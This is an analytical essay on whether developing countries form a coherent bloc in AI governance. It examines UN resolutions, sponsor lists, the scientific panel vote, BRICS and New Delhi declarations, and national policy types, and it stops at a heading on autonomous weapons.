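# Is the "Global South" a coherent bloc with shared interests in AI governance?

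## What is the Global South, and what would make it a bloc on AI?

The Global South is a loose political name for developing and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It has no agreed membership list. Ministers from these countries often present a common position on AI governance (the laws, standards and international agreements by which states try to steer AI). They ask for affordable access to the technology, help building the capacity to use it, control over data about their own people, and an equal say in writing the rules. A bloc is a group of states that makes the same demands, supports the same rules and bargains together. Commentators disagree about whether these countries form one, in part because they disagree about how the governments behave and which governments to count.

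### Where the term comes from

*The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired* (Patrick and Huggins, 2023) traces the phrase to 1969, when Carl Oglesby, an American activist, used it in a Catholic journal to attack the North's dominance during the Vietnam War. Most Western analysts at the time sorted countries into three worlds: the United States and its allies, the Soviet Union and its satellites, and a "Third World" of developing and often non-aligned states. In 1980 a commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, divided the world more simply, with a line between the richer North and the poorer South. The line put India in the South, although the whole country is in the Northern Hemisphere. After the Cold War, "Third World" came to sound insulting, and "Global South" gradually replaced it.

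The closest thing to a membership list for the Global South is the Group of 77 (G77). Developing countries founded it in 1964 to negotiate together at the United Nations, and it now has 134 members. But its membership changes as states join and leave. South Korea, a founding member, left in 1996 when it joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica belong to both groups.

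Patrick and Huggins, both then at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, want analysts to drop the label "Global South" or at least use it sparingly. In their figures, income per head, adjusted for prices, was $28,150 in Malaysia and $3,250 in Zambia. When the UN General Assembly voted in early 2022 on a demand that Russia leave Ukraine, more than 60% of countries in the South sided with Ukraine and about a third abstained. Another Carnegie essay defends the term as an organising principle for imagining a fairer world economy, not as the name of a rigid grouping of nations. Both views can be right, because a term can express a real grievance and still predict very little about how a government will vote.

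### China, the Gulf states and Russia

Some of the countries whose membership in the Global South is doubtful matter more on AI than on most subjects, because they have money, computing power or political aims that the typical developing country lacks.

China is the largest of them. The G77 lists it as a member, but Beijing does not consider itself one, so the group issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China". The state newspaper China Daily (2023) described the country as "not a member" but a steadfast supporter. Xinhua (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson nonetheless called China "the largest developing country" when congratulating the group's new chair. On AI, the gap between China and the rest is very wide. According to the South African Institute of International Affairs commentary *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, China and the United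 States together host roughly 86% of the world's data centre capacity. Africa hosts about 1%.

The Gulf monarchies belong to the G77 as well. KCS Group, a business consultancy, argues in *The end of the Global South?* that their sovereign wealth funds and technology investments put them closer to the world's financial centres than to most developing countries. Sources disagree on whether Saudi Arabia is a member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded, which invited it to join in 2023. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) lists it as a member, and Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance dates its full membership to January 2024. Sahai (2026), in *Managing Divergence*, says that Saudi Arabia has never formally accepted the invitation, though it takes part in meetings.

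Russia co-founded BRICS but has never belonged to the G77, and under the old scheme the Soviet Union led the "Second World". According to Chatham House's *The Rio summit showed that BRICS is less anti-Western* (2025), Moscow calls the countries of the South the "world majority" and sees BRICS as a platform for mobilising them against Western dominance. Russia is therefore a partner of Southern states with its own purposes, so a BRICS text does not necessarily represent the South.

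Including China and the Gulf states in the Global South changes the question of whether it is a bloc on AI, because they have their own chips, capital and leading AI models. The remaining countries rent nearly everything they need for AI.

### Where these countries meet

The G77 is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, and Li and Danish (2024), in *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China*, credit it with allowing these countries to work together there for six decades. BRICS has expanded beyond its founders to include South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, and it held its latest summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Terror, tariffs and AI*, 2026). The G20 includes the largest rich and developing economies, and India, Brazil and South Africa chaired it in turn from 2023 to 2025. The African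 Union and ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, are regional organisations. The AI summits are a separate series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and were later held in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi.

Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) classifies all three earlier summit hosts as Global North, including South Korea, which helped found the G77.

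None of these forums covers all of AI. According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, the G77 coordinates in the General Assembly on economic, budgetary and some social questions, while the Non-Aligned Movement, an overlapping group of about 120 states, coordinates on disarmament. Developing countries therefore discuss funds for AI training in the G77 and autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) in the Non-Aligned Movement, so agreement on funding is weak evidence that they also agree on weapons.

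### Three tests of a bloc

The loosest test is **shared demands**, or whether developing countries ask for the same things. It is loose because asking requires little of a government. One that signs a call for cheaper compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run, gives up nothing, because somebody else would pay. Governments can also use the label "Global South" without taking on a fixed commitment. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that Indonesia invokes it to talk about development and trade, and South Africa to talk about historical inequality and the reform of global institutions.

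**Common rules** are a more demanding test, because a rule binds the governments that support it, along with their companies and police forces. To meet it, these countries would have to adopt similar laws and vote the same way when a rule is contested. India and Brazil signed a joint agreement at the New Delhi AI summit, but they approach AI governance very differently, and Brazil, unlike India, is pressing for rights-based regulation, according to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*.

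Different laws do not always mean different aims, though. *Plural Pragmatism* (2026), a report from Cambridge's Bennett School, compares the African Union, which promotes data sovereignty (a state's claim to decide where data about its people is stored and who may use it), with APEC, a Pacific trade forum that promotes free data flows. It treats both positions as rational responses to different economies and argues that what a rule does matters more than its form. That is a fair point, but in a trade negotiation, a country that wants to keep data at home will still vote against one that wants data to move freely.

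**Joint bargaining** tests whether countries hold to a common position when someone offers them separate deals. Suppose ten governments agree to buy AI chips only on common terms, and the supplier offers one of them early delivery. That government may gain more by accepting than from its share of a joint deal that might never come, but leaving would weaken the other nine's bargaining position. Each government faces the same temptation and knows that the others do too. In a recent case from trade policy, the United States put tariff pressure on BRICS members in 2025. Brazil, which chaired the group that year, responded through bilateral channels rather than through a coordinated BRICS position, as Sahai recounts.

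Each test demands more of members than the last, but a group need not pass them in order. SAIIA argues that BRICS members deliberately regulate differently because their capacities are unequal, so collective bargaining is a more realistic goal for them than harmonised rules. Countries can buy together without having the same laws. Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, similarly finds that enlarging BRICS makes its laws more varied but increases its bargaining power. However, members have to agree before they can use that power, and enlargement has made agreement harder. Sahai reports that the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting of May 2026 produced no joint statement, only a chair's statement that recorded members' reservations, mainly over the Middle East.

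### The case that shared dependence creates shared interests

The case for a bloc starts from ownership. SAIIA argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else, so a country can pass a data protection act and publish an AI strategy while the important decisions are still made abroad. Brazil has a strong data protection law and India requires local data storage, yet both rely on processing power from American platforms. On this argument, both countries are in the same position towards their suppliers and share an interest in changing that position, however much their domestic laws differ.

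Anupama Vijayakumar, a consultant at RIS, a policy institute in New Delhi, looks for common ground in the South's fears and principles on AI. She groups the fears under four headings (extractivism, exclusion, ethnocentrism and enforcement), then compares the AI policies of nine countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Mauritius and Qatar. She finds that their ethical principles converge, though governments interpret them differently. She concludes that the South would do best to back a model led by India. Other countries that want to lead the South might not accept that this follows from the evidence.

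Scholarship on colonialism puts the dependence argument in historical context. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the present economy "data colonialism". They argue that companies now take the record of human life and turn it into profit, as empires took land and labour. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac look for colonial patterns of power in how companies build and test AI systems and in who writes the ethical codes for them.

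Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, gives the most concrete account of what is taken from the South and who takes it. Besides taking data, companies hire low-paid workers in poorer countries to label the material AI systems learn from. Mining firms extract the minerals used in chips and batteries. Developers test early products where legal protection is weak. For example, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. Many African countries have no national data centre, so sensitive records about their people are often stored abroad, for example in Ireland. Png describes mostly large American firms taking these resources, but adds that Chinese companies and investment complicate this account. Scholars have described China's digital projects abroad as everything from neocolonialism to a viable alternative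 to Western domination.

Png concludes that including Southern representatives in AI governance is not enough. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions invite them but leave control of money, agenda-setting and decisions unchanged. She proposes three roles for Southern participants: challenging procedures that shut them out, defining the harms they know first-hand, and supplying other models of governance, such as cooperation between Southern countries and shared decision-making with affected communities.

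Couldry and Mejias defend the word "colonialism" on the grounds that data collection serves the same function as empire, taking a resource on which to build an economy, even though empires ruled by conquest and most people accept an app's terms with a click. A more serious objection to basing a bloc of states on this idea is that Southern governments and firms also collect data from their own citizens. Png gives the example of Kenya, where the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission went to court over the government's national digital identity system, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. Indigenous peoples who claim control over data about their communities also have to claim it from a state, often one that invokes data sovereignty abroad.

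Png replies that the two levels depend on each other, and that curbing foreign monopolies and curbing one's own government are parts of the same effort, even though governments and citizens often want different things. This saves the theory, but the theory then supports solidarity among people harmed by AI, including poor communities in rich countries, better than it supports a common front of governments.

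### The case that the label hides conflicting interests

Countries in similar positions may cooperate, but they may also compete. KCS Group considers competition the norm and calls the Global South a fragmenting bloc "with no common interests". It points out that India and China are military and industrial rivals, Latin American governments are moving in different directions, and African states compete with one another for investment, but none of this evidence is specific to AI. Patrick and Huggins are more careful. They accept that some interests overlap but doubt that a category of some 130 countries is useful to policymakers.

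James Görgen, a public policy specialist, comes close to this view on AI in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, written just after the New Delhi summit of February 2026. He argues that the South excels in rhetoric but avoids collective action. At the summit, 88 countries signed a voluntary declaration, but India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply of chips and AI infrastructure. Brazil did not join, so the two countries left with different prospects of getting American chips.

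Yet Görgen thinks developing countries do have a common interest, and he is angry that their governments failed to act on it. His evidence is about what governments did, and that fits two explanations. India may have wanted something that Brazil does not want, or both may have wanted secure access to chips while only India had a good separate offer. Joint bargaining has to overcome the temptation of such offers, which can break up a group even when its members want exactly the same thing.

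### The case for cooperation issue by issue

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, reject both the view that Southern countries passively take rules from others and what they call "Southern romanticism", the belief that the South can act as a unified front. They mainly argue that what a country can do with AI limits which rules it can sensibly want. India has a huge home market and its own digital public services, while Fiji lacks the computing power and regulators to make similar choices. They sort Southern countries into four types by capability. They expect "loose issue-based coordination" on affordable compute, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, but no "third pole" alongside the great powers in the near term.

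This position can fit almost any evidence, since every group of countries agrees about something. It can be tested by naming the issues in advance, as Cai and Guan do, or by looking at which countries join the coalitions. KCS Group also predicts cooperation issue by issue, but its leading example joins Japan and South Korea with India and Southeast Asian economies to secure semiconductors and minerals. If most AI coalitions look like that one, countries are grouping by their place in the supply chain, and "Global South" explains little. The label would still be meaningful if developing countries repeatedly worked together on compute and local-language data, though they would fall short of a bloc.

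## What do developing countries ask for together?

Developing countries make most of their joint demands on AI at the United Nations, where they hold a large majority of the 193 seats in the General Assembly. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they are useful evidence because the UN publishes which states sponsor each draft.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI, in March 2024. The United States led the drafting. Member states resolved to narrow the digital divides between and within countries and to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The resolution also calls on them to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

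China led a second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted that July. It is about capacity building, meaning help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general", Fortune (2024) reported. The Chinese-led text covers the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms" and help that fits each country's "national needs, policies and priorities", according to the extracts in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*. The first phrase lets suppliers refuse terms they dislike, and the second protects recipients from conditions on how they govern.

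The United States and China were also competing for followers. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described them as jockeying to write the rules, though China co-sponsored the American text at the last minute and the United States later sponsored the Chinese one.

Of the UN's 193 members, 104 sponsored both resolutions, according to a name-by-name comparison of the sponsor lists. The record for the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists 123 sponsors, and the record for its *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists 143.

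| Sponsored | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both resolutions | 104 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, United States |
| Only the US-led one | 19 | Argentina, India, Paraguay, Philippines, Senegal |
| Only the Chinese-led one | 39 | Cuba, Ghana, Iran, Russia, Rwanda |
| Neither | 31 | Jamaica, Mexico, Namibia |

The overlap of 104 states is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears, because much of it follows from the length of the lists. If 123 of the 193 states had signed one list at random and 143 the other, about 91 would have signed both (123 × 143 ÷ 193). The 104 also include the United States, Japan and most of Europe, so the position they share is hardly specific to the South.

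The two drafts began with mostly different sponsors. The American draft had 55 and the Chinese draft had 28, but only four countries were on both initial lists: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia. Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were early sponsors of the American draft, while Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan were early sponsors of the Chinese one. All nine ended up sponsoring both resolutions, joining the second after its first sponsors had submitted it.

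The sponsor lists are better evidence of which large power a government was willing to be associated with than of what it wants from AI. India never sponsored the Chinese-led resolution, yet it has campaigned for wider access to AI and hosted a summit largely on that subject. Its rivalry with China is a more likely reason for not sponsoring than any objection to capacity building.

### The demand for a seat at the UN

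Developing countries want an equal say partly because many of them do not belong to the prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, compared the membership of seven such initiatives. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the South, belonged to none.

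Those 118 countries have a common interest in moving the discussion to a forum where they have a vote. They can share that interest without agreeing on any rule.

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In it they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental discussion of AI governance. They also asked Guterres for voluntary options for financing capacity building, taking into account the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund. Because the options were to be voluntary, no rich country would have to pay.

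The Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025 (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its job is to review existing research in a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (UN General Assembly, 2025), so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for discussion.

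Developing countries had wanted more. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate added that this did not mean the group was giving up its core priorities, notably capacity building and meaningful participation.

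### The vote on the scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly considered Guterres's 40 nominees to the panel. It usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. An Associated Press report in The Republic quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The Assembly approved the nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote.

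Uruguay read a statement for the Group of 77 (2026) that comes close to a full list of shared demands. The group asked for:

- capacity building, with "affordable and sustainable financing"
- technology transfer
- fair data governance and access to data
- more cooperation between Southern countries
- international frameworks that include developing countries fully and respect national sovereignty

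The group backed the nominees for the panel and regretted that anyone had called a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), China's delegate separately urged the panel to make capacity building a "core issue", and Iran's delegate asked it to listen to developing countries.

Roughly half of the G77's voting members took part in the vote, though this is an estimate because the UN's meeting summary gives totals but no roll call. All of the G77's 134 members except Palestine can vote in the Assembly, as can 60 other states. Two of those 60, the United States and Ukraine, did not vote yes, so at least 59 of the 117 yes votes came from the G77. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries. Without Ukraine, which abstained, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which belongs to the G77, that makes 40 countries.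 If all 40 voted yes, at most 77 yes votes came from the G77. Paraguay and Tunisia, also G77 members, took part but did not vote yes, which brings the total to between 61 and 79 of the group's 133 voters.

About half the group missed the vote, although a statement accompanying it was in the whole group's name. Absence is poor evidence of dissent, because small missions miss votes and a state that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted payments by Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to reduce such arrears. The turnout mainly suggests that the panel was not a priority for many governments that afternoon.

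The meeting summary does not include Paraguay's reason for voting with Washington, but the country's alliances are the most likely explanation. WTOP describes President Santiago Peña as one of Trump's closest allies in the region, and Paraguay has recognised Taiwan since 1957, according to *The Strategic Importance of an Unlikely Relationship*. In 2024 Paraguay sponsored the American resolution but not the Chinese one. It does not seem to reject the G77's demands themselves. In September 2026 its Chamber of Deputies hosted a regional meeting where 35 countries approved guidelines for ethical and inclusive AI, aimed at preventing technology gaps in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to La Nación's *Resolución de Asunción* (2026).

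Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, citing the nominee's links to a state-owned bank. This objection was also unrelated to development.

European countries, Russia and American allies in Asia joined the South in voting to defend a UN process against the United States, the leading AI power. The vote therefore isolated the United States more than it distinguished the South from other countries.

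The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, warning that AI was moving towards "increasingly autonomous" systems with profound effects on the economy, security and human rights, according to Última Hora's *ONU alerta de que la IA avanza hacia sistemas más autónomos* (2026). The first Global Dialogue was due in Geneva that month, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. In Geneva on 6 July, Guterres proposed an international pact to protect children from AI, as ABC Color's *La ONU propone un pacto mundial para proteger a los niños* (2026) reported. Parents in rich and poor countries might welcome such a pact, but the G77's requests are mostly about money, technology and data.

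American opposition continued. La Nación's *Trump rechaza regular la IA en la ONU* (2026) reported that Trump rejected regulating AI at the UN in September and criticised a "globalist scheme" of control.

### What BRICS leaders agreed on, and what they left vague

The most detailed joint text is the statement on AI governance that the BRICS leaders issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. BRICS includes Russia, which is outside the G77, but the demands are familiar. The leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and said every country has a right to develop and use AI. They wanted easier access to the technology and its "critical components", fewer barriers to finance, and better access to data for developing countries. They also defended each state's right to make its own AI laws.

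Some of the agreement depends on careful wording. The guidelines apply only to non-military AI, which leaves out the subject on which Russia, China, India and Brazil would find it hardest to agree on a text. The leaders warned against "regulatory fragmentation" while supporting every country's right to its own regulatory framework. Both aims are reasonable, but if eleven governments exercise that right, the result would probably be fragmentation. The leaders also endorsed open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member that wants to keep its models closed can still sign.

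Developing countries' interests also conflict over data. Countries that want to train models need data from elsewhere, while those worried about foreign companies want to keep their own data at home. The leaders supported access to "quality data" for developing countries, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. This does not settle which member prevails when one asks for data that the other's law protects.

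The leaders also avoided saying who should provide the technology, and their statement includes no sum of money or deadline. China signed the statement but is also a supplier, so the demand for cheap access to models and components could in principle apply to Beijing as well as the United States. The text never presents it as a demand on Beijing. The leaders worried that a few actors might control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and create new dependence, but they did not say whether anyone should limit its development.

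The BRICS *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the summit's separate general communiqué, reduces all this to one paragraph and qualifies AI cooperation with the words "in accordance with sovereign laws". For the next step, the longer statement commits members only to "seek to adopt" a common position.

The shared demands can be sincere even when they are worded vaguely. Rich countries also write declarations full of qualifications, and a government may want cheaper compute while disagreeing with its partners about privacy. The wording shows that members agree firmly on what outsiders owe developing countries but only weakly on what members owe one another.

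The G77's February 2026 statement has a similar gap. It mentions sovereignty, equity and transparency but not human rights, although many members had sponsored the American resolution with its human rights clause. As a group, they kept to principles that no member would contest.

Brazil and South Africa took these demands to the G20, where developing countries negotiate with the rich economies. At Brazil's summit in Rio in November 2024, leaders issued a declaration that recognised a role for the UN in AI cooperation and linked AI to narrowing digital divides. A year later in Johannesburg, at a summit the United States boycotted, leaders welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation. Both presidencies got development onto the agenda, but European governments and Japan also had to accept the wording, so it isn't clear from the declarations what Southern governments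 would have written alone.

### The New Delhi Declaration

That problem is worse for the declaration from the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) counts 91 endorsers, but these include international organisations such as the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Other counts are lower, including 89 in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026).

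The declaration has seven headings, which the organisers called "chakras". They include skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. Its practical content is mostly voluntary schemes, such as a charter for spreading access to basic AI tools and a shared collection of AI applications that countries can copy.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that the text from India's summit has no enforceable safety standards and doesn't mention the UN panel or the Geneva Dialogue. The second omission is striking because a central role for the UN is developing countries' most prominent institutional demand, and India had joined the other BRICS leaders in making it seven months earlier.

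The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did countries with almost no computing power. The United States, which has the most, had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year before. Because countries with such different interests signed, the long list of endorsers doesn't show whether the South is united, though some commentators treat it as a victory for the South.

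A distinct Southern position is easier to see by comparing what developing countries ask for on their own with what they agree to alongside richer countries. In its own statements, the G77 asks for technology transfer and affordable financing. The resolution that the United States co-sponsored left technology transfer to agreement between suppliers and recipients, and in New Delhi, countries left access to voluntary charters. What developing countries lose in negotiation is fairly consistent, which suggests that they do share demands. But those demands are mainly about who should pay and who should have access, with little about how governments should regulate AI.

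### Do their publics want the same things?

Surveys suggest people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, including 76% in India, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The researchers used online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, better educated and more often online than the general population, so the real gap may be smaller.

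The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed nationally representative samples in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), with more than 28,000 respondents outside the United States. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In Brazil about half were, roughly the same share as in the United States. Brazilians were closer to Americans on this question than to the hopeful publics people often associate with the South.

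Pew also found that about half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Where so few people know much about AI, their hopes for it could change quickly, and a minister has little basis for citing public enthusiasm as a mandate for a particular AI policy.

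## Do their laws and votes on AI rules agree?

Developing countries' joint statements contain little about how governments should regulate AI. Any agreement on rules would therefore have to be found in the laws individual governments pass at home and the positions they take at the UN on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and autonomous weapons.

### Four kinds of policy at home

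Cai and Guan sort countries into four types by their AI capability and by what their governments most want from AI policy. Capability covers data centres, research, capital, skilled people and regulators. They judge a government's priorities from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

| Type | Capability | Main priority | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
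| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible regional rules, mostly voluntary | Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Their own rules and computing infrastructure | Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| External-embedding | Weak | Templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Cambodia, Costa Rica, Fiji, Uruguay |

China is in none of the four. The report comes from Shanghai, but it treats China, like the United States and the EU, as an outside source of rules that Southern countries must adapt to.

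Most African countries are in the development-first group. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy also presents AI as a means to African development, and it calls for data and models suited to African languages. The strategy is not binding, so members can adopt different policies. Egypt's second national strategy, released in January 2025, aims for "sovereign AI", including a national Arabic-language model, which makes its approach closer to the Gulf states' than to Ghana's. South Africa's draft policy of April 2026 proposed a regulatory authority, an ombudsman and an insurance fund, but the government withdrew it after readers found citations that an AI system had made up.

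Southeast Asian governments agreed on regional principles for companies and governments, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, by keeping them voluntary. Cai and Guan think a binding regional law would fail in the member states least able to apply it. This is plausible, since Singapore ranks 7th in the world and Cambodia 118th in the Oxford Insights index of how ready governments are to use AI. Some members want firmer rules at home. Thailand is drafting a decree modelled on the EU's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025.

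The contrast is sharpest in Latin America. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that tries to balance the protection of rights with innovation. The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 and had not become law when Cai and Guan wrote in July 2026. In Mexico, senators have introduced more than 60 AI bills since 2018, but Congress has enacted none. President Javier Milei of Argentina doesn't want such a law. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would commit to "not regulate preemptively", limit the liability of companies operating AI agents and offer tax incentives, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). The regional guidelines approved in Asunción that month can suit both Brazil's approach and Argentina's because they don't require either government to change its laws.

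Smaller countries often borrow AI policies from international bodies. Costa Rica and Uruguay wrote their national strategies with help from the EU, UNESCO and CAF, a Latin American development bank. Fiji works mainly through the Pacific Islands Forum and has no separate AI strategy, only a plan for an AI framework in its digital strategy. Borrowing saves money, but a government with few technical staff may not be able to enforce what it has copied. In Cambodia, where Chinese and Japanese firms supply most of the AI market, regulators have little power to set terms.

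Borrowing also makes similar laws harder to interpret as evidence of a bloc. If Thailand and a Caribbean state both copy EU rules, their laws will look alike even though the two governments have never coordinated. The similarity would reflect the EU's influence, and it would align each country with Europe at least as closely as with the other.

### How far to trust the classification

The four types are a useful description of what governments say they want, but the ranking by capability is less reliable. Cai and Guan's own figures don't show the pronounced gap in AI readiness that they describe between the rule-balancing and sovereignty-shaping countries, which they place broadly in the top 60, and everyone else. Uruguay ranks 55th but is in the weakest group, while South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th) are in the strongest. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Ghana and Costa Rica all rank between 68th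 and 79th, so the four types overlap in readiness.

Cai and Guan put Uruguay at the bottom because it has few data centres (about 10, compared with about 65 each in South Africa and Mexico), too little computing power and AI industry, and limited capacity to regulate AI on its own. The raw count of data centres is misleading because Uruguay has only about 3.5 million people. Per head, it has about three times as many of them as South Africa and six times as many as Mexico. A small country may still lack the staff to supervise big foreign suppliers, which could justify the placement, but then the types partly measure country size.

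The report also contains factual errors. It describes Vietnam as having no dedicated AI framework, seven months after the law passed. It dates Senegal's national strategy to 2023 in a table but elsewhere says the country is still drafting one. The report covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies. Cai and Guan acknowledge that their sample is limited, that they estimated some capability levels, and that a country can belong to different types on different issues.

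Their prediction that Southern countries will cooperate on single issues doesn't depend much on how each country is classified. They see three obstacles to broader cooperation: countries' capabilities are too far apart, they depend on different suppliers (American cloud services for some, Chinese infrastructure and open models for others), and their priorities conflict. Narrow subjects avoid most of these problems. A government that rents American servers and one that rents Chinese servers can both use better training data in African languages, and Masakhane, an African research network, is already building such datasets. India, Brazil and South Africa, then the past, current and next chairs of the G20, also issued a joint communiqué on AI, data governance and digital public services.

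Cai and Guan concede that most of this cooperation has not gone beyond declarations and working groups to shared funding, joint purchasing or mutual recognition of standards. Mutual recognition matters most for common rules, because it would require a regulator to accept another country's tests in place of its own.

They also warn that India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are "not necessarily faithful agents of the South's collective interests", because all four speak for developing countries while competing for industry and regional influence. This is a good reason not to treat an Indian or Brazilian proposal as the South's position.

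### Frontier AI

Developing countries have been part of the talks on frontier AI from the start. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were among the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul the next year. The Bletchley text was mostly about the risks of the most capable models, but it also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. By the New Delhi summit, access and development had become central topics. Cai and Guan want a separate summit on capability and development alongside the safety meetings.

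Governments had to be more specific at the UN in September 2026, because a proposal to control frontier models was now on the table. Jahangir and Hendrix collected their statements:

- **Nigeria** rejected an approach that puts risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima.
- **Pakistan** took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".
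- **Türkiye** called for a UN convention on AI.
- **Argentina** opposed regulating in advance.
- **India** defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models.

Several of these speakers shared a worry about being shut out. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a capacity-building fund. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules. Someone who believes in a Southern position on frontier AI could fairly cite this shared worry as evidence.

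But governments that share the worry may still vote differently. Suppose a treaty required independent tests before a company released a powerful model. Türkiye might support it, and Pakistan might too if poorer countries were guaranteed a share in the results. Argentina would presumably vote no, and Nigeria and India would have reasons to hesitate. Agreeing in speeches is also fairly easy, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models and most of these governments were talking about rules for other countries' companies.

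On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported it at the launch. Even if all 22 had led G77 countries, they would have represented fewer than one in six of the group's members. Many governments may not have been invited or had time to decide, so the low number is weak evidence of opposition, but the call did not start out as a common Southern cause.

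### The votes on autonomous weapons

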